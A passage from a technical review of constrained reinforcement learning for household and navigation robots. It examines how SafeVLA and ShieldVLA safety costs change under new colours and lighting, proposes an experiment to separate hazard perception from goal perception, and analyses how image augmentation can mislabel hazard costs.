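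These arguments are weaker for household robots. The hazards in Safety-CHORES include walls, doors and furniture, while the goal may be a bowl or a spray bottle. To avoid a collision, the robot often needs to know only that something is in the way, although it does have to recognise dangerous equipment to avoid it. To find a spray bottle, it has to distinguish the bottle from every other object on the shelf. Pretraining also makes rare cost labels less of a problem. Developers usually freeze a VLA model's visual encoder or adjust it only lightly during robot training, as Li and colleagues explain, so whether the encoder's features represent a kettle depends little on how often the robot has collided with one.

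A stalled agent may also incur little safety cost. If hazards are solid, hitting one often disrupts the task too, so success and safety may fall together even if only hazard perception has degraded. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot arms to work around obstacles, reports that removing the safety constraint lowered task success because collisions blocked the arm, loosened its grip or knocked the target away.

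Results from cluttered scenes seem to favour the behaviour claim, but clutter also gives the robot more objects to hit. In *RoboPRO* (2026), clutter lowered the success rates of three unconstrained VLA models by 0.09 to 0.13, while the rate of collisions with objects rose from 0.03 to between 0.27 and 0.37. The rate of collisions with furniture stayed about the same or fell slightly. The added objects alone could account for the rise in object collisions, without any loss of perception.

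### How SafeVLA and ShieldVLA learn to avoid hazards

The most relevant measurements come from two constrained vision-language-action (VLA) models. In these models, a visual encoder turns images into features, a language model combines the features with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into movements.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, started from SPOC, a household-robot policy that had learned by imitating expert trajectories in simulation. They trained it further with PPO in simulated homes. Five kinds of event incur cost: colliding in a tight corner, hitting something the robot saw earlier but that is now out of view, disturbing fragile items, toppling a precariously placed object, and touching dangerous equipment. If $A^r$ and $A^c$ measure how much more reward and cost an action brings than the policy's average, training favours actions with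 a high value of

$$\frac{A^r - \lambda A^c}{1+\lambda}$$

where λ is the usual Lagrange multiplier. At λ = 3, cost has three quarters of the total weight. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy's updates from growing as λ does.

Zhang and colleagues set SafeVLA's cost budget at 20 per cent of the cost incurred by the end of training by FLaRe, a version trained for task performance alone. For finding an object, the budget was 0.2 × 11.5982, or about 2.32. In homes it had not trained in, SafeVLA found the object in 86.5 per cent of episodes at a cost of 1.854, compared with 82.2 per cent and 12.356 for FLaRe. In a separate breakdown, collisions with objects no longer in view made up 1.09 of SafeVLA's remaining cost of 1.77. A visual change could therefore add cost by degrading an earlier view of an object, even if the image is clear at the moment of impact.

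Manan Tayal and Akshay Nambi, who developed *ShieldVLA*, object that the Lagrangian method penalises cost throughout training, including in places where the robot is in no danger. Their alternative comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that asks whether an agent in a given state can still avoid every future violation. It uses a safety margin ℓ, which is positive in a safe situation and negative in a violation, and trains a safety critic $Q^s$ to satisfy

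$$Q^s(x,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^s(x',a')\big]\Big\}$$

where x is the current image, a the action and x′ the next image. An ordinary cost critic adds up future costs, but this one tracks the worst margin ahead, assuming that the robot acts as safely as it can. Suppose the margin is 0.5 now, the best continuation has a value of −0.2, and γ is 0.95. Then $Q^s$ is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × (−0.2) = −0.165. The robot is safe at this moment, but the critic classes the action as unsafe because it leads somewhere from which the robot can't recover.

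A gate then sets the policy's objective for each training image. If $Q^s$ is above a small threshold δ, the policy learns from reward alone. Otherwise it learns only to raise $Q^s$, with a weight that grows while the average cost exceeds the budget.

ShieldVLA gets the margin from a vision-language model. On TurtleBot-Nav, the model scores each training frame on five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. A logistic regression converts the weighted total into ℓ, using one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened. When a plain collision signal replaced this margin, the success rate fell from 0.54 to 0.31 and the cost from 6.90 to 2.80. Tayal and Nambi think the gate then intervened too early and kept the robot out of safe places.

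### SafeVLA under new colours, lighting and materials

Zhang and colleagues tested the finished SafeVLA policy under three visual changes. The colour change affects floors, walls, doors, windows and ceilings. The lighting change varies the brightness, saturation and hue of the lights. The material change gives targets, furniture and other objects new textures and hues. Success here means completing the task, with or without violations.

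| Images | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.865 | 1.854 | 0.928 | 0.372 | 0.637 | 8.984 |
| New room colours | 0.804 | 3.095 | 0.902 | 1.816 | 0.602 | 15.337 |
| New lighting | 0.833 | 2.490 | 0.928 | 0.687 | 0.605 | 8.516 |
| New materials | 0.839 | 2.983 | 0.916 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 8.244 |
| All three | 0.817 | 3.212 | 0.903 | 0.406 | 0.589 | 12.496 |

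The object-finding task is the best direct evidence for the behaviour claim. SafeVLA was within its safety-cost budget of 2.32 on unchanged images and over it under every visual change, while its success rate never fell by more than 0.061. The *SafeVLA* project page describes the impact of these changes as minimal. That is fair for success rate, and for cost relative to FLaRe, but not for staying within the budget.

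The contrast should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. First, SafeVLA started close to its cost limit, so a 25 per cent rise in cost put it over the limit, whereas no minimum had been set for its success rate. Second, the contrast is smaller when measured by failure rate instead of success rate. With new room colours, cost rose by 67 per cent, while the failure rate rose by 45 per cent, from 13.5 to 19.6 per cent.

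Results on the other two tasks are less consistent. In the object pickup task, the safety cost was nearly five times its normal level with new room colours, but almost normal with all three changes together. The combination may have made the robot act more cautiously, or a few bad episodes out of 171 may account for the peak.

In the fetch task, cost appeared to fall under new lighting and under new materials, which would count against any general rule that visual changes raise cost. Those falls are measured against a cost of 8.984 on unchanged images, but Zhang and colleagues' main results give 8.084, and only the lower figure reproduces their headline cost reduction of 83.58 per cent. If 8.084 is correct, cost rose slightly under both changes.

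Recolouring the rooms raised the fetch cost by 71 per cent, while changing the objects' materials did no clear harm. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that the robot stops recognising hazards when their appearance changes. But the room colours include walls and doors, which the robot can also hit, so these conditions don't separate hazards from background. They don't separate hazards from goals either, since the material change alters both.

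### ShieldVLA's robustness test

Tayal and Nambi compared SafeVLA and ShieldVLA on the Safety-CHORES navigation and fetching tasks and on TurtleBot-Nav. In TurtleBot-Nav, a small wheeled robot in a walled arena 6.4 m across is instructed to go to either a red or a yellow ball. An obstacle with a radius of 0.6 m stands between the robot and the ball, and each step inside that radius adds 1 to the cost.

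Each policy's weights stayed fixed, and the visual changes appeared in every frame. The colour change replaced the main colour of the obstacle or scene with one the agent hadn't seen in training. In TurtleBot-Nav, the new colours were purple, teal or dark green. The lighting change made the scene dim or warm-toned. Each variant ran for 200 episodes. In this table, an episode counts as a success only if the agent reaches the goal without any violation.

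| Task | Images | SafeVLA success | SafeVLA cost | ShieldVLA success | ShieldVLA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | Unchanged | 0.34 | 14.6 | 0.54 | 6.9 |
| | New colours | 0.29 | 22.6 | 0.51 | 7.8 |
| | New lighting | 0.30 | 22.7 | 0.59 | 5.7 |
| | Both | 0.30 | 22.7 | 0.51 | 10.7 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | Unchanged | 0.59 | 1.82 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| | New colours | 0.54 | 3.42 | 0.70 | 1.17 |
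| | New lighting | 0.59 | 2.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| | Both | 0.56 | 3.27 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | Unchanged | 0.34 | 8.98 | 0.49 | 5.50 |
| | New colours | 0.31 | 15.1 | 0.45 | 6.20 |
| | New lighting | 0.32 | 8.33 | 0.45 | 6.33 |
| | Both | 0.30 | 12.66 | 0.45 | 7.18 |

On TurtleBot-Nav with both changes, each agent's cost rose by more than half while its success rate fell by 0.03 or 0.04. This is weaker support for the behaviour claim than it would be if the agents had started within the constraint. Before the changes, ShieldVLA's cost was already more than twice its budget of 3 for this task, and SafeVLA's was 14.6.

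Some results are clear exceptions. SafeVLA's fetch cost fell from 8.98 to 8.33 under new lighting. ShieldVLA's navigation cost fell under every change. With both changes, it was about half its value on unchanged images, and success rose slightly. On TurtleBot-Nav, new lighting improved both ShieldVLA's cost and its success. If ShieldVLA's latent state lost information about hazards under these conditions, that did not raise its cost.

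Some of the TurtleBot-Nav figures need checking. SafeVLA has identical results for new lighting alone and for both changes together, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. An appendix gives ShieldVLA's success rate with both changes as 0.54 instead of 0.51, and describes that row as an average over the five separate colour and lighting variants. The variants' success rates do average 0.54, but their average cost is about 7.0, not the 10.7 in the same row. A success rate of 0.34 measured over 200 episodes also has a standard error of 0.033, so a fall of 0.04 could easily be chance.

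### What these measures leave out

A success rate that requires zero violations can't measure goal perception separately, because a robot that hits an obstacle and then reaches the goal counts as a failure, just like one that never finds the goal. Suppose that on clean images, 34 of 100 robots reach the goal safely, 50 reach it after a violation and 16 never reach it. On altered images, the numbers are 30, 30 and 40. The success rate falls only from 0.34 to 0.30, but the share of robots that reach the goal falls from 84 to 60 per cent.

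The two papers define success differently, and comparing their results suggests that unsafe successes are common. On unchanged images, SafeVLA's cost for finding an object is almost the same in both papers (1.854 and 1.82), but its success rate is 0.865 in one and 0.59 in the other. If the test conditions were otherwise alike, SafeVLA reached the right object after committing at least one violation in more than a quarter of episodes.

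The stricter definition does have a use. Every successful episode has zero cost, so all of the cost comes from failures, and the average cost of a failure is

$$\frac{\text{average cost}}{1-\text{success rate}}$$

For SafeVLA on TurtleBot-Nav, the average cost per failure (average cost divided by failure rate) rose from 14.6 / 0.66 = 22.1 to 22.7 / 0.70 = 32.4. If only the failure rate had risen, the average cost would have been 15.5 instead of 22.7, so most of the increase came from the higher cost per failure. ShieldVLA's average cost per failure also rose, from 15.0 to 21.8.

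A failure could incur more cost for several reasons. The robot might fail to see the obstacle and drive through the middle instead of clipping the edge, or it might get stuck inside. It might also fail to find the ball, wander around the arena and cross the obstacle several times. Test episodes on TurtleBot-Nav end when the robot reaches its goal or after 400 steps, so a robot that can't find the goal has more time to incur cost. In that case, the rise in cost would come from worse goal perception, contrary to the perception claim.

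Safety cost can rise even when hazards are as easy to see as before. When Zhang and colleagues replaced words in the instructions with synonyms and left the images unchanged, FLaRe's success rate fell from 0.822 to 0.570 and its cost more than tripled, from 12.356 to 41.475. However, FLaRe has no safety constraint. SafeVLA, which has one, reacted differently. Changing the order of the instruction cut its success rate to 0.195, and its cost fell to 1.285. SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop when it could not reach the goal.

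Zhang and colleagues conclude that SafeVLA's safety is largely decoupled from task success. They report a correlation of −0.18 between cost and success (p = 0.014), which they treat as no correlation because it isn't significant at the 1 per cent level, though it is at the more common 5 per cent level. The correlation is weaker than FLaRe's −0.39, but the test doesn't show that it is absent.

Separate measurements avoid much of this confusion. *SafeDojo* reports one success rate that ignores collisions and another that counts only collision-free runs. On one of its tasks, fixing the Lagrange multiplier instead of letting it adapt raised overall success from 60 to 68 per cent but lowered collision-free success from 48 to 46 per cent. SafeDojo's generalisation test moves the obstacles without changing their appearance, so it doesn't show how visual changes affect perception.

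### Can the gate explain ShieldVLA's robustness?

Tayal and Nambi attribute ShieldVLA's lower cost under visual change to its safety critic. They argue that the critic gives more pessimistic values when the images are uncertain, so the gate fires earlier and steers the policy into recovery. SafeVLA's Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, can't adjust after training.

Like the multiplier, ShieldVLA's gate can't adjust anything after training. It selects which loss updates the policy, and there were no updates in the robustness test. Tayal and Nambi deploy the policy without the critic or the gate, which they present as an advantage of the method. So even if dim light makes the critic more pessimistic, the robot never receives its output. However, an appendix lists a gate threshold for the test runs and refers to "shielding filters", which might mean that a gate was active in some of them. If so,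 the explanation could work, but the tested system would not be the one the paper describes.

A more likely explanation is that training with the gate produced a policy that keeps farther from obstacles. If one policy passes 5 cm from an obstacle and another passes 25 cm from it, the same 20 cm perceptual error would make the first hit the obstacle but not the second. This is an inference, and it doesn't explain why ShieldVLA's navigation cost fell below its normal level. That drop would also require the robot to act more cautiously in unfamiliar conditions, for example by moving less.

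ShieldVLA's training signal also gives some reason to suspect that the policy learned general caution. On Safety-CHORES navigation, the vision-language model's score ranked an unsafe frame as riskier than a safe one only 54.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The test counted every frame of an unsafe episode as unsafe, which makes the score look worse than it is. Still, a policy trained on such a weak signal might learn to keep its distance from everything without learning much about which things are dangerous.

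On TurtleBot-Nav, Tayal and Nambi also tested the same safety critic as an ordinary penalty, without the gate. The cost was 7.8, compared with 6.9 with the gate and 14.6 for SafeVLA, so the critic and its training signal seem to matter more for cost than the gate does. They didn't report how the penalty version performed with new colours and lighting. That test could help, because if the penalty version proved just as robust, the gate could not be the reason for the robustness.

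### An experiment that could decide

None of these tests measured what the latent state contained. To compare hazard and goal perception, an experimenter would need to alter hazards and goals separately and measure perception separately from behaviour.

The simplest arena would have flat, non-physical hazards, so that an agent can drive through one and continue the task. Hazards and goals would be discs of the same size, with the same contrast against the floor. Half the agents would train with blue hazards and green goals and the other half with the colours swapped, in case one colour is easier for the encoder. After training, the experimenter would recolour only the hazards, only the goals, or both, as Distracting Safety Gymnasium allows, at several strengths from barely visible to complete.

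To measure perception, the experimenter would record the agent's routes on clean images and then render the same routes again with the new colours. This keeps the positions identical, whereas an agent driving freely would end up in different places once it started to make mistakes. A small network, the decoder, would learn from clean recordings to predict the positions of the nearest hazard and the goal from the latent state. For SafeVLA, which has no world model, it could use the features that the action decoder receives. With E for the average position error, the share of accuracy lost is

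$$D = \frac{E_{\text{altered}} - E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{guess}} - E_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $E_{\text{guess}}$ is the error of a decoder that ignores the latent state. D is 0 if nothing has been lost and 1 if the decoder might as well guess. For example, if the hazard error goes from 10 to 60 cm and guessing gives 110 cm, then D is 0.5. If the goal error goes from 15 to 40 cm and guessing gives 115 cm, D is 0.25. The perception claim predicts a higher D for hazards than for goals at the same strength of change.

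Even when D is high, the latent state might still encode the hazard in a form that the clean-image decoder can't decode. Training a second decoder on altered images would test this. If the second decoder detects the hazard and the first does not, the encoder has kept the information, but the policy may be unable to use it because it was also trained only on clean images.

Behaviour needs separate tests in which the agent drives freely. The experimenter would record total cost, whether the agent reached the goal (regardless of violations), and how long it took. Dividing the cost by the number of times the agent came near a hazard would show whether each encounter had become more dangerous or the agent had just had more of them.

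The condition with new goal colours is most likely to expose a false inference. If cost rises there while hazard decoding stays accurate, the extra cost comes from searching for the goal, not from missing hazards. If both objects change and D is equal for hazards and goals, but the agent exceeds its cost budget while still reaching most goals, then the behaviour claim is true for that agent and the perception claim is false. If D is higher for hazards but cost does not rise, the perception claim is true and the behaviour claim is false, probably because the agent has slowed down or stopped.

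Making hazards and goals the same size removes one proposed reason why hazard perception might degrade first. A second round could shrink the hazards, or give cost labels more weight in training, to measure how much each contributes. The experiment would also need more episodes than the existing tests used. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.05 in a goal-reaching rate near one half would require roughly 1,600 independent episodes per condition, though reusing the same layouts across conditions should reduce that number.

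## Data augmentation and randomised rendering

Training the agent on altered images is the most direct defence, whether it loses sight of hazards or goals first. Data augmentation edits recorded frames, while randomised rendering changes the simulated scene before the camera records it. Both have helped agents that only maximise reward, but there is almost no evidence on whether they help constrained agents. Constrained agents also face a further risk, because an edit that does not affect reward can hide the hazard that causes cost.

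### Random shifts

Many agents store their experience and learn from random samples of it. A sample contains an image, the action taken, the reward, the next image and, in a constrained agent, the cost. Augmentation applies a random edit f(x, ν) to the image x, where ν is the random settings, such as the distance of a shift. The action, reward and cost labels stay the same. Training then pushes the value network to give the edited image the same value as the original, and the encoder learns to ignore whatever the edit changed.

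Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, introduced a simple version called DrQ. It pads each 84-by-84-pixel frame by 4 pixels on every side and cuts a random 84-by-84 window out of the result, which shifts the picture by up to 4 pixels. The reward critic Q learns from

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(f(x'_i,\nu'_{i,k}),a'_{i,k}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_Q=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(Q\big(f(x_i,\nu_{i,m}),a_i\big)-y_i\Big)^2$$

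where x′ is the next image, a′ is the policy's action there, and N is the number of samples. DrQ averages the target $y_i$ over K shifted copies of the next image and the error over M shifted copies of the current one. Both numbers are 2 in the main experiments.

The SAC algorithm did worse without shifts as its encoder grew from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, a sign of overfitting. Adding shifts made encoders of all sizes perform similarly. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents to operate a laboratory instrument from images, also found that shifts significantly helped both algorithms tested.

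DrQ's scores show that shifts speed up learning, but they are weak evidence that an agent trained with shifts would recognise a hazard in a new colour. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) turned the shifts off after the first 500,000 steps of a running task, and performance improved slightly. Its explanation is that shifts mainly counter instability early in training.

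### Stronger edits

In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested ten augmentations with RAD, a method that trains a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on augmented images without changing its loss. Cutout puts a small black patch in the frame. Colour jitter adds noise to hue, saturation and brightness. Random convolution changes the frame's colours by passing it through a filter with random weights. The table gives scores for some of these augmentations on three games whose test levels differ from the training levels in appearance and structure. Each agent trained on 200 levels.

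| Game | No edit | Crop | Cutout | Colour jitter | Random convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 4.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| StarPilot | 20.3 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 20.6 | 11.0 |
| Jumper | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

Colour jitter cut the BigFish score by about two thirds. But colour jitter and random convolution helped more than cropping in a modified version of the game CoinRun, where the test levels had unfamiliar backgrounds, floors and obstacles. An augmentation seems to help when it resembles the change the agent will face and preserves the features the task depends on.

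Strong edits can also destabilise learning. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, identify two causes. If the next image is edited too, the target jumps around with each random edit. And if the critic learns from edited images alone, the hardest of them can dominate its updates and spoil its estimates for ordinary images. Their method, SVEA, computes the target y from the clean next image and trains the critic on both versions of the current one:

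$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SVEA}}=\alpha\,\big(Q(x_t,a_t)-y\big)^2+\beta\,\big(Q(f(x_t,\nu),a_t)-y\big)^2$$

Both weights, α and β, are usually 0.5. Hansen and colleagues tested SVEA on a simulated robot arm. They trained it in one fixed scene and then randomised the camera position, colours, lighting and background. These are the success rates:

| Training method | Reach a mark: training scene | Reach a mark: altered scenes | Push a cube: training scene | Push a cube: altered scenes |
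|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts only (DrQ) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| DrQ with random convolution | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

SVEA clearly did best in the altered scenes, but it still lost a third of its success at pushing the cube. Its benefit also depended on the augmentation used. On a simulated walking task with video backgrounds, SVEA scored 819 with random overlay, which blends another picture into the frame, but 612 with random convolution, below DrQ's 682. With random colours instead of videos, SVEA scored 760 with random convolution and 749 with random overlay, both above DrQ's 520.

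Recent methods often include these edits as one component. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) picks overlay or convolution with equal probability for each batch of training images. *VIGOR* (2026) describes an earlier method, DG2A, that creates altered images with the image generator Stable Diffusion, guided by maps of the important regions. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a platform game in which the experimenter can vary one visual factor at a time, and report that pixel-based agents still often fail when only the appearance changes.

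### Augmenting a cost critic

DrQ, RAD and SVEA have no cost critic. SVEA's loss extends to one naturally, though none of the three papers tests this extension:

$$y^c=c_t+\gamma_c\,\bar Q^c(x_{t+1},a_{t+1}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_c=\alpha\,\big(Q^c(x_t,a_t)-y^c\big)^2+\beta\,\big(Q^c(f(x_t,\nu),a_t)-y^c\big)^2$$

Here $\bar Q^c$ is a slowly updated copy of the cost critic, and $a_{t+1}$ is the policy's action in the next state.

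The clean target probably matters more for cost than for reward. Suppose the robot drives towards a hazard, and the clean next frame has a predicted future cost of 10. If a cutout patch covers the hazard in that frame, the prediction could fall to almost 0, and the critic would learn to predict a low cost for driving towards the hazard. Computing the target from the clean frame avoids this error, which later updates would otherwise pass back to earlier steps.

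Like the cost critic, the policy must be robust, because it chooses the actions. SVEA trains its policy only on clean images, and the policy becomes robust through the encoder it shares with the critic. In Safe SLAC the cost critic doesn't train the encoder, so adding augmented images to the critic's loss would do little for a policy that later acts in fog. The augmented images would have to go into the world-model loss instead. The encoder would receive the augmented frame, and the networks that take its latent state as input would learn to predict the clean frame, the reward and the cost.

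Another option is to train the policy directly for consistency. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) distinguishes implicit methods, which train on edited images, from explicit ones, which add a penalty when the policy or critic gives different outputs for two versions of the same image. It also describes SADA, a later method that edits the inputs of both policy and critic. For a constrained agent, a consistency penalty on the policy would directly train the network that runs at deployment.

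DrQ augments only stored frames, so the agent still acts on clean images while it gathers experience. If the Lagrange multiplier λ depends on the cost of those episodes, as in Safe SLAC, it is based only on costs incurred with clean images. A policy can therefore satisfy its cost budget throughout training and still exceed it as soon as the images change.

### Randomised rendering

A simulator can vary the scene itself. For example, stable_worldmodel, a software package of simulated tasks, lets the user vary the colours of blocks and floor, the camera angle and the strength of the light. Hansen and colleagues trace the approach to Tobin and colleagues, who trained a network to locate objects in randomised simulated images and found that it then worked better on real ones. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that its main requirement is control over how the data are generated. Augmentation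 needs only the recorded frames, so it also works on footage from a real robot.

Rendering can make changes that an image filter can't easily imitate, such as repainting only one hazard or moving a lamp so that the shadows move too. It can also move the camera, which shifts near objects more than far ones, whereas shifting the image moves them all by the same number of pixels.

For constrained agents, randomised rendering has two further advantages. The simulator computes cost from the true state, so a repainted hazard keeps its correct cost label. The agent also acts on the altered images during training, so hazards it misses in dim light add to its measured cost and raise λ. But λ depends only on the average cost, so a policy that fails in the dark can still meet its budget if dark episodes are rare enough.

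A correct label doesn't help if strong recolouring makes goals and hazards indistinguishable. Randomising sizes changes the task as well as the picture, because a larger hazard covers more of the floor.

Stone and colleagues trained agents with distractions switched on, which amounts to randomised rendering. This improved reward far more with background distractions than with colour distractions. VIBR, by Dupuis and colleagues, also requires value learning to work equally well across different views of the same state.

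### When an edit makes the cost label wrong

Kostrikov and colleagues call an edit optimality-invariant if it leaves the value of every action unchanged. A constrained agent needs this to hold twice:

$$Q(x,a)=Q(f(x,\nu),a) \quad\text{and}\quad Q^c(x,a)=Q^c(f(x,\nu),a)$$

An edit that erases a hazard can be valid for reward but wrong for cost. Hazards are non-physical, so removing one from the scene changes neither the robot's motion nor the reward it could earn by driving straight through.

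Some edits also make the stored action wrong. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent rewarded for moving right, where the reward may no longer fit the image after a rotation. Mirroring causes a similar problem for safety. Suppose a hazard lies on the left and the robot safely turns right. In the mirrored frame the hazard is on the right, but the stored action is still a right turn with a cost of 0, so the critic learns that turning towards a hazard is safe.

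Even a small shift can matter when the camera sits on the robot. In an 84-pixel-wide frame with a 90-degree field of view, a 4-pixel shift near the centre moves an object 1 m away by nearly 10 cm. A hazard that the robot would miss by 5 cm can then appear to lie in its path, while the frame keeps its "no cost" label. If the robot's body is in view, as in many simulated walking tasks, a shift moves body and hazard together and preserves the distance between them.

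**Cutout.** Suppose a hazard fills 8 by 8 pixels of a 64-by-64 frame and is equally likely to be anywhere in it. Of its 57 × 57 = 3,249 possible positions, a 16-by-16 black patch covers it completely in 9 × 9 = 81, or 2.5 per cent. If the hazard is more distant and fills only 4 by 4 pixels, the patch covers it completely in 4.5 per cent of positions.

Now suppose that half of 1,000 frames contain the larger hazard, with a future cost of 10, and that the other half show clear floor and have a future cost of 0. After cutout, about 12.5 of the hazard frames look like clear floor with a black patch. The critic can't tell them from the 500 that really are clear, so the squared loss pushes its prediction for all of them towards the average:

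$$\frac{12.5\times 10}{512.5}\approx 0.24$$

Training with random cutout could train the robot to treat a blocked view as nearly harmless. This is right for patches that land at random, but it would be badly wrong for a smear in the middle of the lens, which tends to hide whatever lies straight ahead.

RAD applies the same edit to every frame in a short stack. This preserves information about motion, but a patch that stays in place can erase a hazard from the whole stack, and memory can't then recover it. Moving the patch between frames would let the agent use an earlier view, and would be a better match for brief glare than for a permanent smear.

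**Colour jitter.** Safety-Gymnasium's documentation gives no colour values for its objects, so this example uses the original Safety Gym's green goal, cyan vases and blue hazards. Their hues on the colour wheel are 120, 180 and 240 degrees. If jitter adds 120 degrees to every hue in the frame, the goal takes on the hazards' original blue hue.

When a goal and a hazard are both in view, the network can still tell them apart by comparing their hues, because the jitter shifts both equally. It can't do this when the robot sees only one of them and they look alike apart from colour. If half the blue discs in the training images are jittered goals with a future cost of 0, and the other half are real hazards with a future cost of 10, the critic learns to predict 5 for both, which is too low for the hazard and too high for the goal. The prediction depends on how often the robot sees each object.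 Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists eight hazards and one goal at the first level with hazards, so the average could be much closer to 10, and the robot might avoid the goal instead of driving into hazards.

### Keeping hazards recognisable

The easiest remedy is to limit the edit. If jitter moves hues by at most h degrees in either direction, the hue ranges of goals and hazards don't overlap as long as h is below 60. Where hitting a vase also has a cost, h must be below 30, because the green of the goals and the cyan of the vases are only 60 degrees apart. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) goes further and leaves out colour edits in games where an object's colour matters. A less strict option is to edit only some of the images. *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that random shifts helped in some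 Atari games and hurt in others, and that editing each image with a probability of 0.1 was a good compromise.

Hue jitter over a small range gives limited protection. Jitter of 30 degrees may prepare a robot for yellowish light, but it would not prepare the robot for a blue hazard repainted orange, because the two hues are about 150 degrees apart.

Masks allow strong edits elsewhere in the frame. With m equal to 1 on the pixels of hazards and goals and 0 on all others, the training image becomes

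$$\tilde x = m\odot x+(1-m)\odot f(x,\nu)$$

Without a simulator to supply exact masks during training, the experimenter has to estimate which pixels matter. Echchahed and Castro describe a method by Yuan and colleagues that perturbs pixels, measures how much the agent's decisions change, and edits only the pixels that have little effect. For safety, the measurement would have to include the cost critic, since an agent trained only on reward has no incentive to react to a non-physical hazard. Even then, if the critic does not respond to a hazard, the method would treat that hazard as irrelevant and could erase it.

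Masking also raises two concerns, both of which are inferences. First, the agent never trains on hazards with altered colours, so it learns nothing about repainted ones. Second, it might learn to recognise hazards as the only naturally coloured patches in a distorted frame, a cue that would disappear when real light tinted everything. SVEA's clean copies should weaken this shortcut because they lack that contrast.

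Colour can be varied freely if a second cue, such as shape, distinguishes hazards from goals. If every hazard were a triangle and every goal a disc, the critic could still predict cost after any change of hue. The shapes must be recognisable at the camera's resolution, though, and a triangle 4 pixels wide looks much like a disc. Depth is another possible cue, and *DeGuV* (2025) uses it to guide robot-manipulation agents, but it can't distinguish a circle painted on the floor from the floor itself.

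All of these options lengthen training. *DeGuV* notes that augmentation widens the range of images the agent has to master and makes learning less efficient. For a constrained agent that learns on a physical robot, slower learning can also mean more constraint violations before the policy becomes safe.

### Missing measurements of cost

Searches found no study that compares a constrained agent's cost with and without image augmentation. In safe reinforcement learning, "augmentation" often refers to something other than images. *Saute RL* (2022) augments the agent's state with a variable that tracks the remaining safety budget. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) augments a recorded dataset by relabelling the total reward and cost of its trajectories.

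A few studies come close to isolating the effect of data augmentation or randomised rendering in safe reinforcement learning. Wilcox and colleagues trained LS3's encoder on random crops, but their main comparisons are with other algorithms and don't isolate the effect of the crops. Zollicoffer and colleagues' study of frame rejection includes an agent trained with Gaussian noise, but has no cost budget. Lesy and colleagues trained constrained agents under changing colours and backgrounds, but their aim was to test a way of learning representations.

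Studies that measure only reward can show that an encoder still recognises the objects that earn reward when the background or colour changes. They can also show which augmentations destabilise a critic, and a cost critic trained with the same kind of loss probably has the same weakness. But they can't show whether the latent state retains information about a small hazard. The mark and the cube that Hansen and colleagues' robot arm needed to see both affected its reward. An agent could match the arm's gains even if its encoder discarded all information about hazards on the floor.

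Better task performance can even raise cost. Suppose that in fog an unaugmented robot completes two trips per episode and an augmented one completes ten. Each trip passes one hazard, both robots miss 20 per cent of hazards, and each miss adds 10 to the cost. The expected cost per episode rises from 4 to 20, although both robots detect hazards equally well. A study of augmentation would therefore need to report both total cost and cost per hazard encountered, on clean images and on images with recoloured hazards. It would also need to compare the same constrained agent trained with no edits, shifts, strong colour edits, and strong colour edits that leave the hazards unchanged.

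## Learning representations that ignore distractors but keep hazards

Augmentation requires the experimenter to decide beforehand which changes the agent should ignore. Representation learning is meant to produce the same tolerance by training the encoder, on the agent's own experience, to keep only the information that matters for acting. For a constrained agent, what the encoder keeps depends on the training signal. An encoder trained to reconstruct the image keeps distractors, such as a video playing on a wall, along with hazards on the floor. One trained only on reward can discard the distractors, but it may also discard the hazards, since neither changes the reward.

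Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, use driving to illustrate the first problem: a reconstruction loss rewards a model as much for redrawing leaves as for redrawing traffic lights. Removing the decoder is not enough to solve this. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models*, report that models which predict latent states instead of pixels still do worse when backgrounds change or distractors appear. The second problem is specific to constrained agents. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) points out that one representation has to support both the reward and the constraint, and that errors in the representation affect both.

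### Distance by consequences

Toso and colleagues address this problem with a bisimulation encoder, which groups situations by their consequences instead of their appearance. Two situations are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar situations. Two frames that differ only in the video on the wall are bisimilar, although most of their pixels differ.

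Exact equality is too strict for learned models, so Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, start from a graded version, the bisimulation metric:

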